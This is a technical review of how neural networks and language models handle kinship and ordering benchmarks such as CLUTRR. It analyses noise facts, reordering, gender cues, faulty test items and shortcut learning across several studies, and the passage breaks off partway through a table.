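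Agreement can also fall below chance. In an earlier form of the line test, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions of a question in only 38% to 40% of pairs once the line had 256 people or more. With 400 pairs at each length, coin tosses would give 50%, plus or minus about 5 points. The presentation itself must therefore be affecting the answer, for example because the model leans towards "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. In a very small test, a low score may just be bad luck, since a guesser gets three or fewer of ten yes-or-no questions right 17% of the time.

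### Reordering and rewording

The equivalent prompts in the line test changed both the order and the wording of the facts, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. Jiang and Zhai ran separate controls for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. When they only reshuffled the facts, accuracy went from 93.1% to 93.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 94.1% to 93.6% for GPT-5. When they inverted every fact but kept the order, accuracy fell to 84.1% for GPT-4.1 and 82.4% for GPT-5. When they also reshuffled the inverted facts, accuracy barely changed.

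These models were thus much more sensitive to wording than to order, at least on this task. But the original prompts were already in random order, so the control compared one shuffle with another. It could not show whether the models do better when the facts are in chain order, as they would if they used the left-to-right shortcut. Jwa and colleagues started from chain order, which may be one reason shuffling hurt their models' performance so much more.

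### When the test gives away a cue

A program that alters test items can add a clue to the answer. In the earlier version of the line test, for lines of up to 1,024 people, the program always inverted the facts nearest the back of the line. If Dan was last, behind Carl, his fact always read "Dan is behind Carl", while the first person's fact nearly always kept the form "Amy is in front of Bob". A model could usually answer by finding the sentence that began with a name from the question and copying its direction word.

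Jiang and Zhai then spread the inverted facts at random along the line, keeping the people, the order of facts and the number of inversions the same. Accuracy on the equivalent prompts fell in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary. It fell most for GPT-5 with "before" and "after", from 90.5% to 82.8%. The models had probably been benefiting from the link between wording and position.

The clue could change whether rewording the prompts seemed to help or hurt. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 77.1% of the original prompts right. On the reworded but equivalent prompts, it got 82.6% right with the clue and 74.9% without it.

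The clue also affects the study's results on reasoning. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 reached 99.4% invariance on lines of up to 1,024 people, but those prompts contained the clue. At 2,048 people its invariance fell to 67.0%, with 94.0% accuracy on the original prompts and 65.0% on the equivalent ones. At that length the program chose the inverted facts at random, so the clue disappeared at the same time as the line became longer.

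A paired test can only detect a model's dependence on features that differ between the two versions of an item. For example, an even older version of the program listed the names in the order of the line. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on such prompts scored almost 100% and had 99.9% invariance, because both versions of each item contained the ordered list. When the names were in random order, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the original prompts and 66.1% on the equivalent ones.

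### Faulty test items

CLUTRR accepts one answer per story, but in real families more than one is often possible. Its rules make a wife's son a "son", although he could be a stepson. The rule set in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* therefore allows two answers in some cases. The uncle of a person's child may be that person's brother or brother-in-law, and the child's grandparent may be the person's parent or parent-in-law.

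Jwa and colleagues report that about 47% of their CLUTRR questions can be read as involving step-relatives or in-laws. Removing these left 2,307 questions. When they also excluded questions where half-siblings could change the answer, only 330 remained, all with k = 2, so the strictest selection can't test long chains. *Attention at Absolute Zero* counts only nine ambiguous stories out of 1,048 because it relies on the benchmark's own rules, which ignore stepfamilies.

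Ambiguity affects some measures more than others. If a model answers "mother" in one order and "mother-in-law" in another, its answer has changed even if both answers are defensible, but the one marked wrong may not be an error. A comparison between two versions of the input can also remain valid despite ambiguity. Six of the seven models tested by Jwa and colleagues did better with only the needed facts than with the whole story, and the same six did so when the ambiguous questions were left out.

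*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) lets a method give several answers and counts the response as correct if any answer matches the label. This is fairer when a story is ambiguous, but it also favours methods that list more answers.

Added noise can also change the correct answer, and it caused most of the 16 faulty items in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*. In one item, a man's daughter has an aunt, and a noise fact makes that aunt the man's wife, so she should be the girl's mother. In nine others, the noise fact was correct in the family graph, but the sentence named the wrong person. The paper's system seemed to get 37 of 400 answers wrong, and the faulty items account for nearly half of those. Errors introduced by noise inflate the accuracy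 drop because the clean version of the story does not contain them.

Added noise can contradict the original chain even when the chain itself is left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues left it unchanged when they built seven kinds of noise, but they chose some of the new relations at random. A random relation between two people on the chain may be false, so a test that includes it measures how a method handles conflicting facts as well as unneeded ones.

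Small test sets make all of these problems harder to detect. The 400 items above included 100 for each type of story, and the system scored 97% on clean stories, 84% with supporting noise, 92% with irrelevant noise and 90% with disconnected noise. With separate groups of 100, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 8 points. The 13-point gap between clean stories and supporting noise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point gap between irrelevant and disconnected noise could easily be.

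Unreadable answers can also distort the scores. In the line test, Gemma-4-31B often started explaining its reasoning and hit the 20-token limit. On lines of 128 people, its readable answers agreed in 96% to 98% of pairs across several vocabularies. When Jiang and Zhai counted unreadable answers as disagreements, agreement was between 14% and 44%.

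## Kinship models trained on clean facts and tested with extra facts

Li and Minervini trained sequence models and graph models on the same clean kinship items, then made the tests harder by lengthening the chains or adding noise facts. Recurrent networks did best on the long chains but got every item wrong on the noise tests.

### The networks and their training

Twelve of the networks read linearised graphs. Six of these are recurrent: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a GRU and a bidirectional version of each. Three others use attention, two are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over neighbouring symbols, and one is a bag of embeddings. Five more networks are graph models. The graph attention network from the 2019 work and AGNN both use attention, GCN and its simplified form SGCN pool the neighbours' vectors without learned attention, and RGCN has separate weights for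 each type of relation.

The two families also differ in how the query reaches the final layer. A graph model passes its messages first and then picks out the vectors of the two people in the query, which by then reflect their surroundings in the family. It joins these to an average over everyone in the graph. A sequence model encodes the facts and the query separately and combines them only at the end. Multiplying two joined vectors by a matrix is the same as multiplying each by its own part of the matrix and adding the results, so the final layer computes

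scores = W_F·emb(F) + W_Q·emb(Q).

The query therefore shifts the score of each kinship word by the same amount whatever the facts are. A network of this form cannot even look up stated facts reliably. Suppose one list says that B is A's father and D is C's son, while another says that B is A's son and D is C's father. Let f_1 and f_2 be the margins by which the two lists favour "father" over "son", and let q_1 and q_2 be the margins that the queries (A, B) and (C, D) add. Four right answers would require

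f_1 + q_1 > 0, f_1 + q_2 < 0, f_2 + q_1 < 0, f_2 + q_2 > 0.

Together, the first and last conditions require f_1 + f_2 + q_1 + q_2 to be positive, but the middle two require it to be negative, so no weights can satisfy all four. This limit does not show up when training on clean facts, because the query always names the two ends of the only chain in the list.

For the length tests, Li and Minervini trained each network on chains with k = 2 and 3, and again on chains with k = 2, 3 and 4. The noise tests have their own clean training set with k = 2 and 3. The *Dataset Card for CLUTRR* lists 8,098 training, 2,026 validation and 447 test stories for it. Li and Minervini chose each network's settings, such as the size of its vectors, by its results on the validation stories, once by lowest loss and once by highest accuracy. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the networks with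 the highest validation accuracy.

### Long chains without noise

The table gives the share of right answers on ten-fact chains.

| Network | Trained on k = 2, 3 | Trained on k = 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| LSTM | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| GRU | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Multi-head attention | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Bag of embeddings | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GCN | 0.26 | 0.32 |
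| Graph attention | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| SGCN | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| RGCN | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| AGNN | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Adding four-fact chains to the training data widened the recurrent networks' lead from modest to large. The bidirectional versions scored 0.80 to 0.93, about the same as the others. On chains of two to four facts, the recurrent and graph networks trained on those lengths all scored at least 0.95, so they differ substantially only on chains longer than those in training.

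Message passing may explain part of the graph models' decline. The 2019 graph attention network used three rounds of it, so the vector of a person at either end of a ten-fact chain can reflect only the nearest three facts. The four facts in the middle can reach the final layer only through the average of all the people's vectors. In 2025, *When No Paths Lead to Rome* still described standard graph networks as struggling with CLUTRR's longer chains.

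In October 2026, Minervini and other colleagues returned to the length test in *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation* (Cagiano, Molfetta et al., 2026). They trained a GRU on clean chains of two and three facts, with at most 80 examples for each answer word. The network received only the relation words in chain order, without names. It scored 0.90 at k = 4 and 0.53 at k = 10, compared with 0.97 and 0.62 for the GRU in Li and Minervini. A network can therefore come close to the 2022 scores using only the left-to-right shortcut, although the 2022 networks may still have used names.

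Cagiano and colleagues also tested models that tie relations to fixed positions, by giving three standard classifiers a table with one column for each position in the chain. On chains of four to ten facts, the classifiers got only 10% to 16% right, while counts of the relation words, which ignore order, gave 27% to 43%. Adding the position columns to the counts let the classifiers fit 99% of their training examples but lowered their accuracy on the longer chains. Blanking every position after the third made no difference to their predictions, because they had learned to use the first three positions, the only ones filled in training.

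Training on longer chains did not fix this. Adding 20 four-fact examples per answer word, instead of 20 more short ones, raised accuracy by 37 to 76 points at k = 4 but by at most 3 points on longer chains. Four-fact chains helped the 2022 recurrent networks much more, probably because recurrent networks reuse one step for every fact.

### Scores with noise facts

The table compares the clean-trained networks' scores on three-fact chains with and without noise.

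| Network | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, LSTM, GRU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Their bidirectional versions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-head attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bag of embeddings | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Convolutional | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional with highway layers | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
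| Graph attention | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AGNN | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GCN | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| RGCN | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SGCN | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A second attention network also scored zero on all three types of noise, and a third got at most three items in a thousand right. Choosing the settings by lowest validation loss hardly helped. With those settings, the best of the recurrent and attention networks averaged 0.03 on disconnected noise.

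The convolutional networks and the bag of embeddings never learned the task properly and fit only 67% to 75% of their training examples. Yet they usually did better on noisy items than the LSTM, which fit 99.6%. Text models that read the same items as prose scored between 0.32 and 0.65, so reading facts in sequence does not by itself reduce the score to zero.

The graph models SGCN and RGCN also lost most of their accuracy when supporting noise added a loop, though they kept it when the extra facts formed dead ends or separate groups. Both models are permutation-invariant, so the order of the facts did not cause the drop. Their clean training data contained no loops.

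The data files mark the type of noise with a number, but the numbers are not documented consistently, so anyone reusing the data should check them. The guide to CLUTRR's generator, GitHub's *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, assigns 2 to supporting facts and 3 to irrelevant ones, and Li and Minervini follow it. The *Dataset Card* swaps the two in its list of codes, although the names of its data splits match the generator. A reader who relied on the card's list would wrongly conclude that dead ends, rather than loops, cause SGCN and RGCN to fail.

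### Why a score of zero is informative

Eight designs scored 0% on every type of noise, although random guessing would score about 4.5%. Scores this far below chance suggest a systematic error.

However, the tests contain fewer independent questions than they appear to. The generator can draw test items from a limited pool of relation patterns, and the example command on GitHub for clean robustness data uses this option. For a network that takes triples as input, two stories with the same pattern differ only in the names. The published scores suggest that the k = 2 test contains very few patterns. The bag of embeddings scored exactly 0.5 on it in every run, and the convolutional network's 0.20 ± 0.26 is what ten runs would give if four scored 0.5 and six scored zero.

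If each noise test contained only five patterns, a guesser would miss all five 79% of the time, so a single score of zero would be weak evidence. But eight designs with ten runs each on three noise tests would make 1,200 guesses, and about 55 of them should have been right by chance. A shared systematic error remains the better explanation, though the evidence comes from fewer distinct families than the total of 447 stories would suggest.

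One possible explanation is that the network applies the left-to-right shortcut to every relation in the list, including the noise. Take the clean chain (Clara, husband, Henry), (Henry, son, Mark), (Mark, sister, Lucy), which makes Lucy Clara's daughter. If the disconnected fact (Alice, husband, Peter) follows it, the network would combine "daughter" with "husband" and answer "son-in-law". If the noise fact is (Alice, sister, Jane) instead, the network would still answer correctly by luck, because a daughter's sister is also a daughter. A network using this shortcut would therefore score low, but it would score exactly zero only if the test contained no noise that happens to leave the answer unchanged.

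The prediction also depends on where the noise triples appear in the list. The *Dataset Card* describes one field for the edges of the family graph and another for their relation words, but neither it nor Li and Minervini's account of the input gives the order of the noise edges. If the noise always comes last, a network that used only the first three facts would get every three-fact item right, so the zeros would rule out that explanation. Using only the first three facts could produce the zeros if the noise comes first or in the middle.

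The names may also indicate people's positions in the chain. The published sample records number the people along the chain as 0, 1 and 2, with the query running from 0 to 2. A network that received these numbers as names could learn that the highest number marks the end of the chain, and an additional person would then break that pattern. Sinha and colleagues guarded against this in their text models by randomising the placeholders for each story.

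### The missing shuffle experiment

Li and Minervini conclude that sequence models are "very sensitive to the order of sequences", but their paper contains no experiment that only shuffles the facts. The claim is their interpretation of the noise results. Adding a noise fact also lengthens the input, may move other facts to new positions, and usually introduces new people. It also requires the network to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, which training on clean facts did not.

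The length tests make two of these explanations less likely. A three-fact chain with one noise fact is as long as a clean four-fact chain. After training on k = 2 and 3, the eight designs scored 0.68 to 0.97 on clean four-fact chains and at least 0.48 on clean six-fact chains. These chains also contain more people than any in training. Longer inputs and additional people lower accuracy, but they do not reduce it to zero as long as every new fact continues the chain.

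The noise tests cannot show whether the networks failed because they combine facts in listing order or because they use every fact they receive, regardless of order. The bag of embeddings, which ignores order, scored 0.00 on supporting noise, so a model can fail this badly without depending on listing order. It is also plausible that the networks used every fact, because the additive final layer prevents the query from selecting the relevant ones.

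Four small changes to the test would help separate the explanations. For each explanation, the table shows the expected effect of these changes on a network trained on clean facts if that explanation alone applied.

| Change to a clean three-fact item | Combines facts in listing order | Uses every fact, in any order | Fails on longer inputs | Fails on additional people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the three facts | Answers often change | No change | No change | No change |
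| Add a noise fact, then move it from last to first | Answers often change between positions | Same answer in both positions | Same failure in both positions | Same failure in both positions |
| State one chain fact twice | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Extend the chain to four facts | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

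Li and Minervini ran only the last of these. The first would be the easiest to add, because a three-fact item has only six orderings and the trained networks could answer all of them in seconds. The shortcut gives the right answer for some shuffled lists, so the experimenter should report the flip rate and worst-order accuracy as well as mean accuracy.

The 2026 study does not fill the gap, because Cagiano and colleagues tested only clean chains, with the relations always in chain order.

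### Two results for the graph attention network

Li and Minervini's best result on noise contradicts the original benchmark paper. Both teams trained a graph attention network on clean chains, and both networks got every clean item right.

| Study | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.17 |
| Li and Minervini | 1.0 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

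Chance cannot explain the gap on supporting noise. Sinha and colleagues describe their ± figures as standard errors over ten runs, but ten scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.24 cannot have a standard error above about 0.14. The reported ±0.20 must therefore be the standard deviation across runs, which makes the standard error about 0.06. Mixed-up noise codes cannot explain the gap either, because the later network did well on both of the noise types that are confused in the card.

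Sinha and colleagues attributed the drop to loops, which were absent from their network's training data. The later results support this for SGCN and RGCN, but also show that some graph attention networks can handle loops without training on them. For disconnected facts, Sinha and colleagues reported no loss of performance, although their score fell from 1.0 to 0.80. Messages cannot pass between disconnected parts of the graph, but the network's final layer also receives a vector for the whole story, through which unrelated people may influence the answer. In the later study, GCN's final layer receives an average over everyone in the graph, and its score fell to a similar 0.79.

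The two networks have the same name but are built differently. The 2019 network joined a 20-number vector for each relation to a 100-number vector for each person, and ran three rounds of message passing. Li and Minervini used 100 numbers for each relation and 500 for each person, with ten attention heads. They also added a separate matrix that processes the joined vectors when the network updates a person. Richer relation vectors could make it easier to tell needed facts from unneeded ones, but neither study varied these vectors while keeping everything else fixed.

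The data differed as well. Sinha and colleagues report ten runs on different randomly generated stories, while Li and Minervini used the published data sets. If the published sets contain few relation patterns, a network that happens to handle them all gets a near-perfect score, and newly generated stories might reveal more failures.

Model selection probably matters too. Sinha and colleagues chose their settings on the length task and kept them for the noise tests, while Li and Minervini tuned each network separately for each training set. Neither procedure exposes clean-trained networks to noise, and results on clean validation items cannot show which networks will handle noise well. The graph attention network, SGCN and RGCN all fitted about 99.6% of their clean training examples, but their scores on supporting noise ranged from 0.36 to 0.99.

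The choice of settings sometimes made a large difference in Li and Minervini's own results. After training on k = 2 and 3, AGNN scored 0.78 on five-fact chains with the settings that gave the highest validation accuracy, and 0.33 with those that gave the lowest validation loss. When the graph attention network's settings were chosen for lowest validation loss, its scores on supporting noise had a standard deviation of 0.22 across runs, compared with 0.02 for the version in the table, so at least one run must have scored much lower than 0.99. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to run both versions on the same newly generated families and swap their relation vectors and settings one at a time.

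## Gender words as a cue in kinship stories

Extra facts ruined the scores of the recurrent networks that had learned from clean triples. In the original CLUTRR study, however, several text models did better with extra facts than without them. Sinha and colleagues trained six text models on clean stories and got these shares of right answers:

| Text model | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
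|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| BiLSTM with averaging | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Relation network | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| MAC | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| BERT with an LSTM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A BiLSTM is a bidirectional LSTM, the relation network compares sentences in pairs, and MAC goes over the story several times with attention. These models gained 8 to 18 points from supporting facts and 6 to 23 from irrelevant ones, while the two models built on BERT gained nothing.

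Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences help by revealing who is male and who is female. Disconnected facts did not help, which fits this explanation because they never mention the people in the chain. BERT may have had less to gain because its pre-training had already taught it how English marks gender. The team replaced first names with numbers for BERT and with placeholders for the other models, so any advantage BERT got from pre-training must have come from pronouns and kinship words.

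### What a model gains by knowing gender

The 22 kinship words are 11 relations with a male and a female form each. A model that always finds the relation but guesses the gender gets 50% right. A model that knows only the gender still has 11 words to choose from and gets about 9%. Knowing the gender is therefore worth little alone, but it can double the score of a model that already knows the relation. In general,

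accuracy = r × g,

where r is the share of stories in which the model finds the right relation, and g is the share of those in which it also has the right gender.

The stories do not always reveal the gender that the answer requires. In one of Sinha and colleagues' samples, Charles has a son called Christopher, and Randolph "had a nephew called Christopher". The correct answer is that Randolph is Charles's brother. If a placeholder replaced "Randolph", nothing in the story would rule out "sister". Adding a sentence about Randolph's wife would rule it out, because every married couple in CLUTRR is a man and a woman.

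The paper prints 14 sample stories in full. In eight, a kinship word such as "sister" or "father" shows the gender of the person the answer describes. In four, only a pronoun does. The other two are Randolph's story and Samuel's, in which a reader can tell that Samuel is the father only because the children's other parent is their "mom". Pronouns can also be misleading. Samuel's story has the phrase "Kenneth and her mom", although Kenneth is male in the data.

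These samples allow a rough check of the explanation. If noise left r unchanged for the BiLSTM with attention and raised g to 100%, the rise from 0.58 to 0.76 implies that g was 76% on clean stories. In the 14 samples, a network that understood kinship words but not pronouns, and guessed the rest, would have a g of 79%. One that also understood pronouns would reach 93% and have much less to gain. The explanation therefore works for this network if it made little use of pronouns.

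Gender cues explain less well why the BiLSTM with averaging rose from 0.53 to 0.76 with irrelevant facts. An irrelevant path attaches to one of the two people in the query, so if it attaches to each equally often, it can supply the missing gender in only half of the stories. Gender alone could then produce the whole gain only if the network got the gender right about 53% of the time on clean stories, barely better than guessing. That is hard to believe, because most stories contain a kinship word that shows the gender.

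### Other possible reasons for the gain

The mix of chain lengths may have exaggerated the benefit of noise. Li and Minervini reran the text models on the published data sets and reported scores for each length separately. The table shows the versions with the highest validation accuracy, all trained on clean stories. The noise columns are for k = 3.

| Text model | Clean, k = 2 | Clean, k = 3 | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
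|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| BiLSTM with averaging | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Relation network | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| MAC | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Three of the five models did worse on two-fact stories than on three-fact ones. Including two-fact stories only in the clean test would lower these models' scores on that test and so inflate the apparent benefit of adding noise. Sinha and colleagues combined both lengths in their tests and did not report separate results.

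At k = 3 the benefit is smaller, but all five models still did better with irrelevant facts, by 3 to 14 points. With supporting facts, the change ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20, and the model with the largest gain had a standard deviation of 0.23 in its scores across runs. Three models also gained 3 to 8 points from disconnected facts, which the gender explanation does not predict.

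Faulty stories are another possible cause. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* describes a system in which GPT-3, a language model, turns each sentence into a fact and a logic program derives the answer. The system never trained on CLUTRR, yet its scores on the original data followed nearly the same pattern as those of the BiLSTM with attention: 68.5% on clean stories, 82.8% with supporting facts, 74.8% with irrelevant facts and 67.4% with disconnected ones. On the corrected data, it did best on clean stories.

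This system had little need for extra gender clues, because GPT-3 was given the first names and predicted everyone's gender. The paper attributes the low scores on the original data to errors in the stories and family graphs. Some of the text models' gain may therefore have come from a disproportionate number of faulty stories in the clean test set.

Supporting facts could also help a solver that misreads one sentence in the chain, because it may still reach the right relation through the loop. This would raise r, whereas gender clues would raise g, and the two effects cannot be distinguished from total accuracy.

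### When a gender word is evidence

The gender of the person the answer describes is real evidence, because it determines which kinship word is correct. In Donald's story, that person is Dorothy, and the word "sister" in (Michael, sister, Dorothy) shows that she is female. A model that uses this word to choose "aunt" over "uncle" is reasoning correctly.

Other people's genders have no bearing on the answer. If Donald's mother had a sister called Dorothy, she would still be his aunt.

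Linearised graphs make it easy for a network to learn an unreliable shortcut instead of checking the right person's gender. When the triples are in chain order, the last relation word always describes the person in question. A network can then get the gender right on every clean training example by copying it from the last relation word, although the word's position is not why this works. If (Dorothy, son, Kevin) is added to the end of Donald's list, the last relation word becomes "son", and a network that knows the relation but copies the last gender answers "uncle".

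The same network would be right if Dorothy's child were a daughter. If noise ends with men and women equally often, a network that finds every relation but copies the last gender will get half the answers right. Copying alone therefore cannot explain why the recurrent networks scored zero on noisy triples, unless all the noise in the test sets happened to end with the wrong gender. Those networks probably got the relation wrong as well.

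### Good scores at length 2

Li and Minervini remark that most models trained with noise may use gender cues to predict well on two-fact chains, while three-fact chains remain difficult for some of these models.

The networks that read triples did less well on three-fact items than on two-fact items. After training on supporting noise, all six recurrent networks got every two-fact item with that noise right, and 89% to 96% of the three-fact items. With irrelevant noise, their accuracy fell from 100% on two-fact items to between 80% and 89% on three-fact items. But the graph models fell by about as much with irrelevant noise, from 100% to between 85% and 91%. The bag of embeddings fell much further, from 100% to 38% with supporting noise and to 28% with irrelevant noise.

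A network that used only gender would score about 9%, so the networks with perfect scores must also have identified the relations. That may have been easy, because these two-fact tests, like the clean one, seem to contain very few distinct patterns. With supporting noise, the convolutional networks' averages of 0.90 ± 0.21 and 0.85 ± 0.24 are consistent with ten runs that each scored either 0.5 or 1. A network can do well on such a test by handling a few patterns, regardless of what it has learned about gender.

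The text models are a better test of the remark, because only they read pronouns. With irrelevant noise, they scored 0.87 to 0.93 at k = 2 and 0.47 to 0.53 at k = 3, which is consistent with the remark. But with supporting noise, three of the five did better on the longer chains. The relation network, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.74. A gender cue may have contributed to some of these results, but the scores are no particular evidence that it did.

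### How to test the gender explanation

Neither paper removes or swaps gender words, or counts gender errors separately from relation errors, so neither tests the explanation they propose.

The easiest test would be to score relation and gender separately, which needs only the models' saved answers. If the correct answer is "aunt", for example, "uncle" gets only the relation right and "mother" gets only the gender right. If the extra sentences helped by revealing gender, adding them should raise gender accuracy and leave relation accuracy about the same.

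A second test would separate the effect of gender information from the effect of the extra family relation that conveys it. One version of a clean story could add "Dorothy is a woman", and another could add "Dorothy is Kevin's parent", which states a relation but leaves her gender unknown. If gender explains the gain, only the first addition should help.

The experimenter could also remove gender from the task by writing "parent", "sibling" and "they" throughout and asking for one of the 11 relations. Noise should then no longer raise accuracy. If it still does, the text models were benefiting from something else, such as the second route that supporting facts provide.

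To find out whether a model uses the wrong person's gender, one can swap genders one person at a time:

| Change to Donald's story with Kevin added | Correct answer | Answer if the model copies the last gender |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Aunt | Uncle |
| Dorothy's son becomes a daughter | Aunt | Aunt |
| Donald's father becomes his mother | Aunt | Uncle |
| Dorothy becomes a man | Uncle | Uncle |

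The answer should change only when Dorothy's gender does. A model that copies the last gender would instead change its answer when Kevin becomes a girl. In prose, each swap has to change the name, the pronouns and the kinship words together, or the story will contradict itself.

### Gender errors in language models

Language models usually see the characters' real names, which are strong evidence of gender. The system that used GPT-3 to predict gender got 97 of 100 clean stories right on the corrected data, so it must have predicted the gender of the person in question correctly in at least those 97. But names can mislead. Zhang and colleagues print a CLUTRR story that mentions a man "and his son Dana", and many readers would take Dana for a woman.

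Zhang and colleagues also give examples of language models failing to use gender evidence. In one story, a mother has to help "him" with "his homework", but the model recorded the child's gender as unknown. In another, the model identified Jacob as male but answered "grandchild" where the benchmark required "grandson", so it got no credit even though the relation was right.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) uses letters as people's names, so models can infer gender only from the relation words. Each model received ten facts about a four-generation family of 11 people, such as "A is the father of B", and had to infer all the other relations. Every model contradicted itself at least some of the time, mostly about in-laws and gender. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labeled one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. Researchers can detect such contradictions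 without an answer key, because the two answers cannot both be right in this kind of family.

Models can also get the gender right and the relation wrong. *Does Entity Abstraction Help Generative Transformers Reason?* (2022) prints five CLUTRR examples on which its transformers made five errors in total, all with the right gender. They answered "uncle" or "aunt" for a father-in-law or mother-in-law, and "son" or "son-in-law" for a grandson. Five errors from chosen examples are weak evidence of how common each type is, but total accuracy would not distinguish them from errors that also get the gender wrong.

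*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to the gender-neutral test. Its 500 family problems use the words "parent", "siblings" and "married" and state gender separately, as in "Julia is female". The models must answer with a gendered word such as "aunt". Three of the four models got 97% to 98% right without any visible reasoning, so they could combine neutral relation words with separate gender facts. The fourth, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, got 65%. Some of its wrong answers were words outside the accepted list, including "grandchild".

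Pashby compared these problems with versions that use invented words. A prompt might define "nuk(x,y)" as "x is a parent of y" and then use "nuk" to state the facts. Accuracy was 5 to 36 points lower with the invented words, although the family, the gender facts and the question were the same. When the three models that Pashby ran locally could reason for up to 512 tokens, the difference shrank to about one point or less.

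Given this result, if accuracy falls when an experimenter replaces "sister" with an unusual gender-neutral phrase, the unfamiliar wording may be the cause. The test therefore also needs an equally unfamiliar gendered phrase as a control. Pashby's experiment cannot replace tests that remove or swap genders, because both of its versions state the same ones. It also has no separate score for gender. In the one failure that Pashby describes in detail, the correct answer was "son-in-law". With invented words, three models answered "husband" and one answered "brother-in-law", so all four had the gender right.

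### Removing other surface cues

In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) removed other cues in controlled experiments on two-step questions. They tested two sizes of LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, all older language models, and gave them two facts with each question that together gave the answer. On QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shuffling the words within both facts had little effect, even though this destroys the sentences and is a much harsher change than reordering whole facts. The models were probably not restoring the word order internally, because when asked to do so, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%.

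Removing the words of the answer from the facts did much more damage. The table shows accuracy on QASC in per cent.

| Facts in the prompt | LLaMA 2, 13B | LLaMA 2, 7B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts intact | 90 | 74 | 97 |
| Words shared by the two facts removed | 88 | 47 | 90 |
| Answer words removed | 75 | 40 | 83 |
| No facts | 55 | 43 | 79 |

Shared words link the two facts, as "Michael" links the two facts about Donald's family. The larger LLaMA model scored almost as well without them, so it often found the answer without combining the facts. The smaller model lost 27 points without them, so removing the answer words was not the only change that affected scores.

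Mehrafarin and colleagues then used Bamboogle, whose questions the models could rarely answer from memory. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Shuffling the words of both facts lowered the score by 11 points for the larger LLaMA model and 19 for Flan-T5. They then turned the names, dates and numbers in the answers into gibberish, so that a model could no longer answer a "when" question by picking out a date. With these cues gone, shuffling lowered the score by 39 points for LLaMA and 38 for Flan-T5.

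One cue can therefore hide a model's dependence on another. Flan-T5 scored 96 with the original answers and 97 with gibberish ones, but recognisable names and dates mattered a great deal once the word order was also removed. Kinship tests could have the same problem. A model that can use either pronouns or first names might keep its accuracy when only one of them is removed, so experimenters need to remove these cues together as well as separately.

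Another method is to train a model on only part of each input and see how well it does. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) did this with four commonsense reasoning benchmarks. On two of them, models trained on partial inputs scored nearly as well as models trained on whole inputs. In one of these two, the model must choose which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. Other researchers had already found that models could exploit words such as "not" in this benchmark, and had released a version that balanced them out. *Shortcutted Commonsense* used the balanced version, and partial inputs were still nearly enough, so other cues remained.

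For CLUTRR, the equivalent would be to train a model only on the genders of the people in the query. If all 11 relations are equally common, it should get about 9% right. A higher score would mean that some relations are more common than others or that gender and relation are correlated in the data, and 9% would then be too low a baseline for judging what a model gains from gender.

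## Training on noisy and reordered data

If a network is trained only on clean facts, nothing in its training requires it to learn which facts matter. One remedy is to add noise facts to the training data. Li and Minervini did this with one type of noise at a time. Their recurrent networks learned to handle the type they were trained on, but many then got clean items wrong.

### One type of noise at a time

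Each noise-trained network learned from chains with k = 2 and 3, all with the same type of noise. The table shows accuracy at k = 3 for the versions of the LSTM and the graph attention network with the highest validation accuracy.

| Training facts | Network | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
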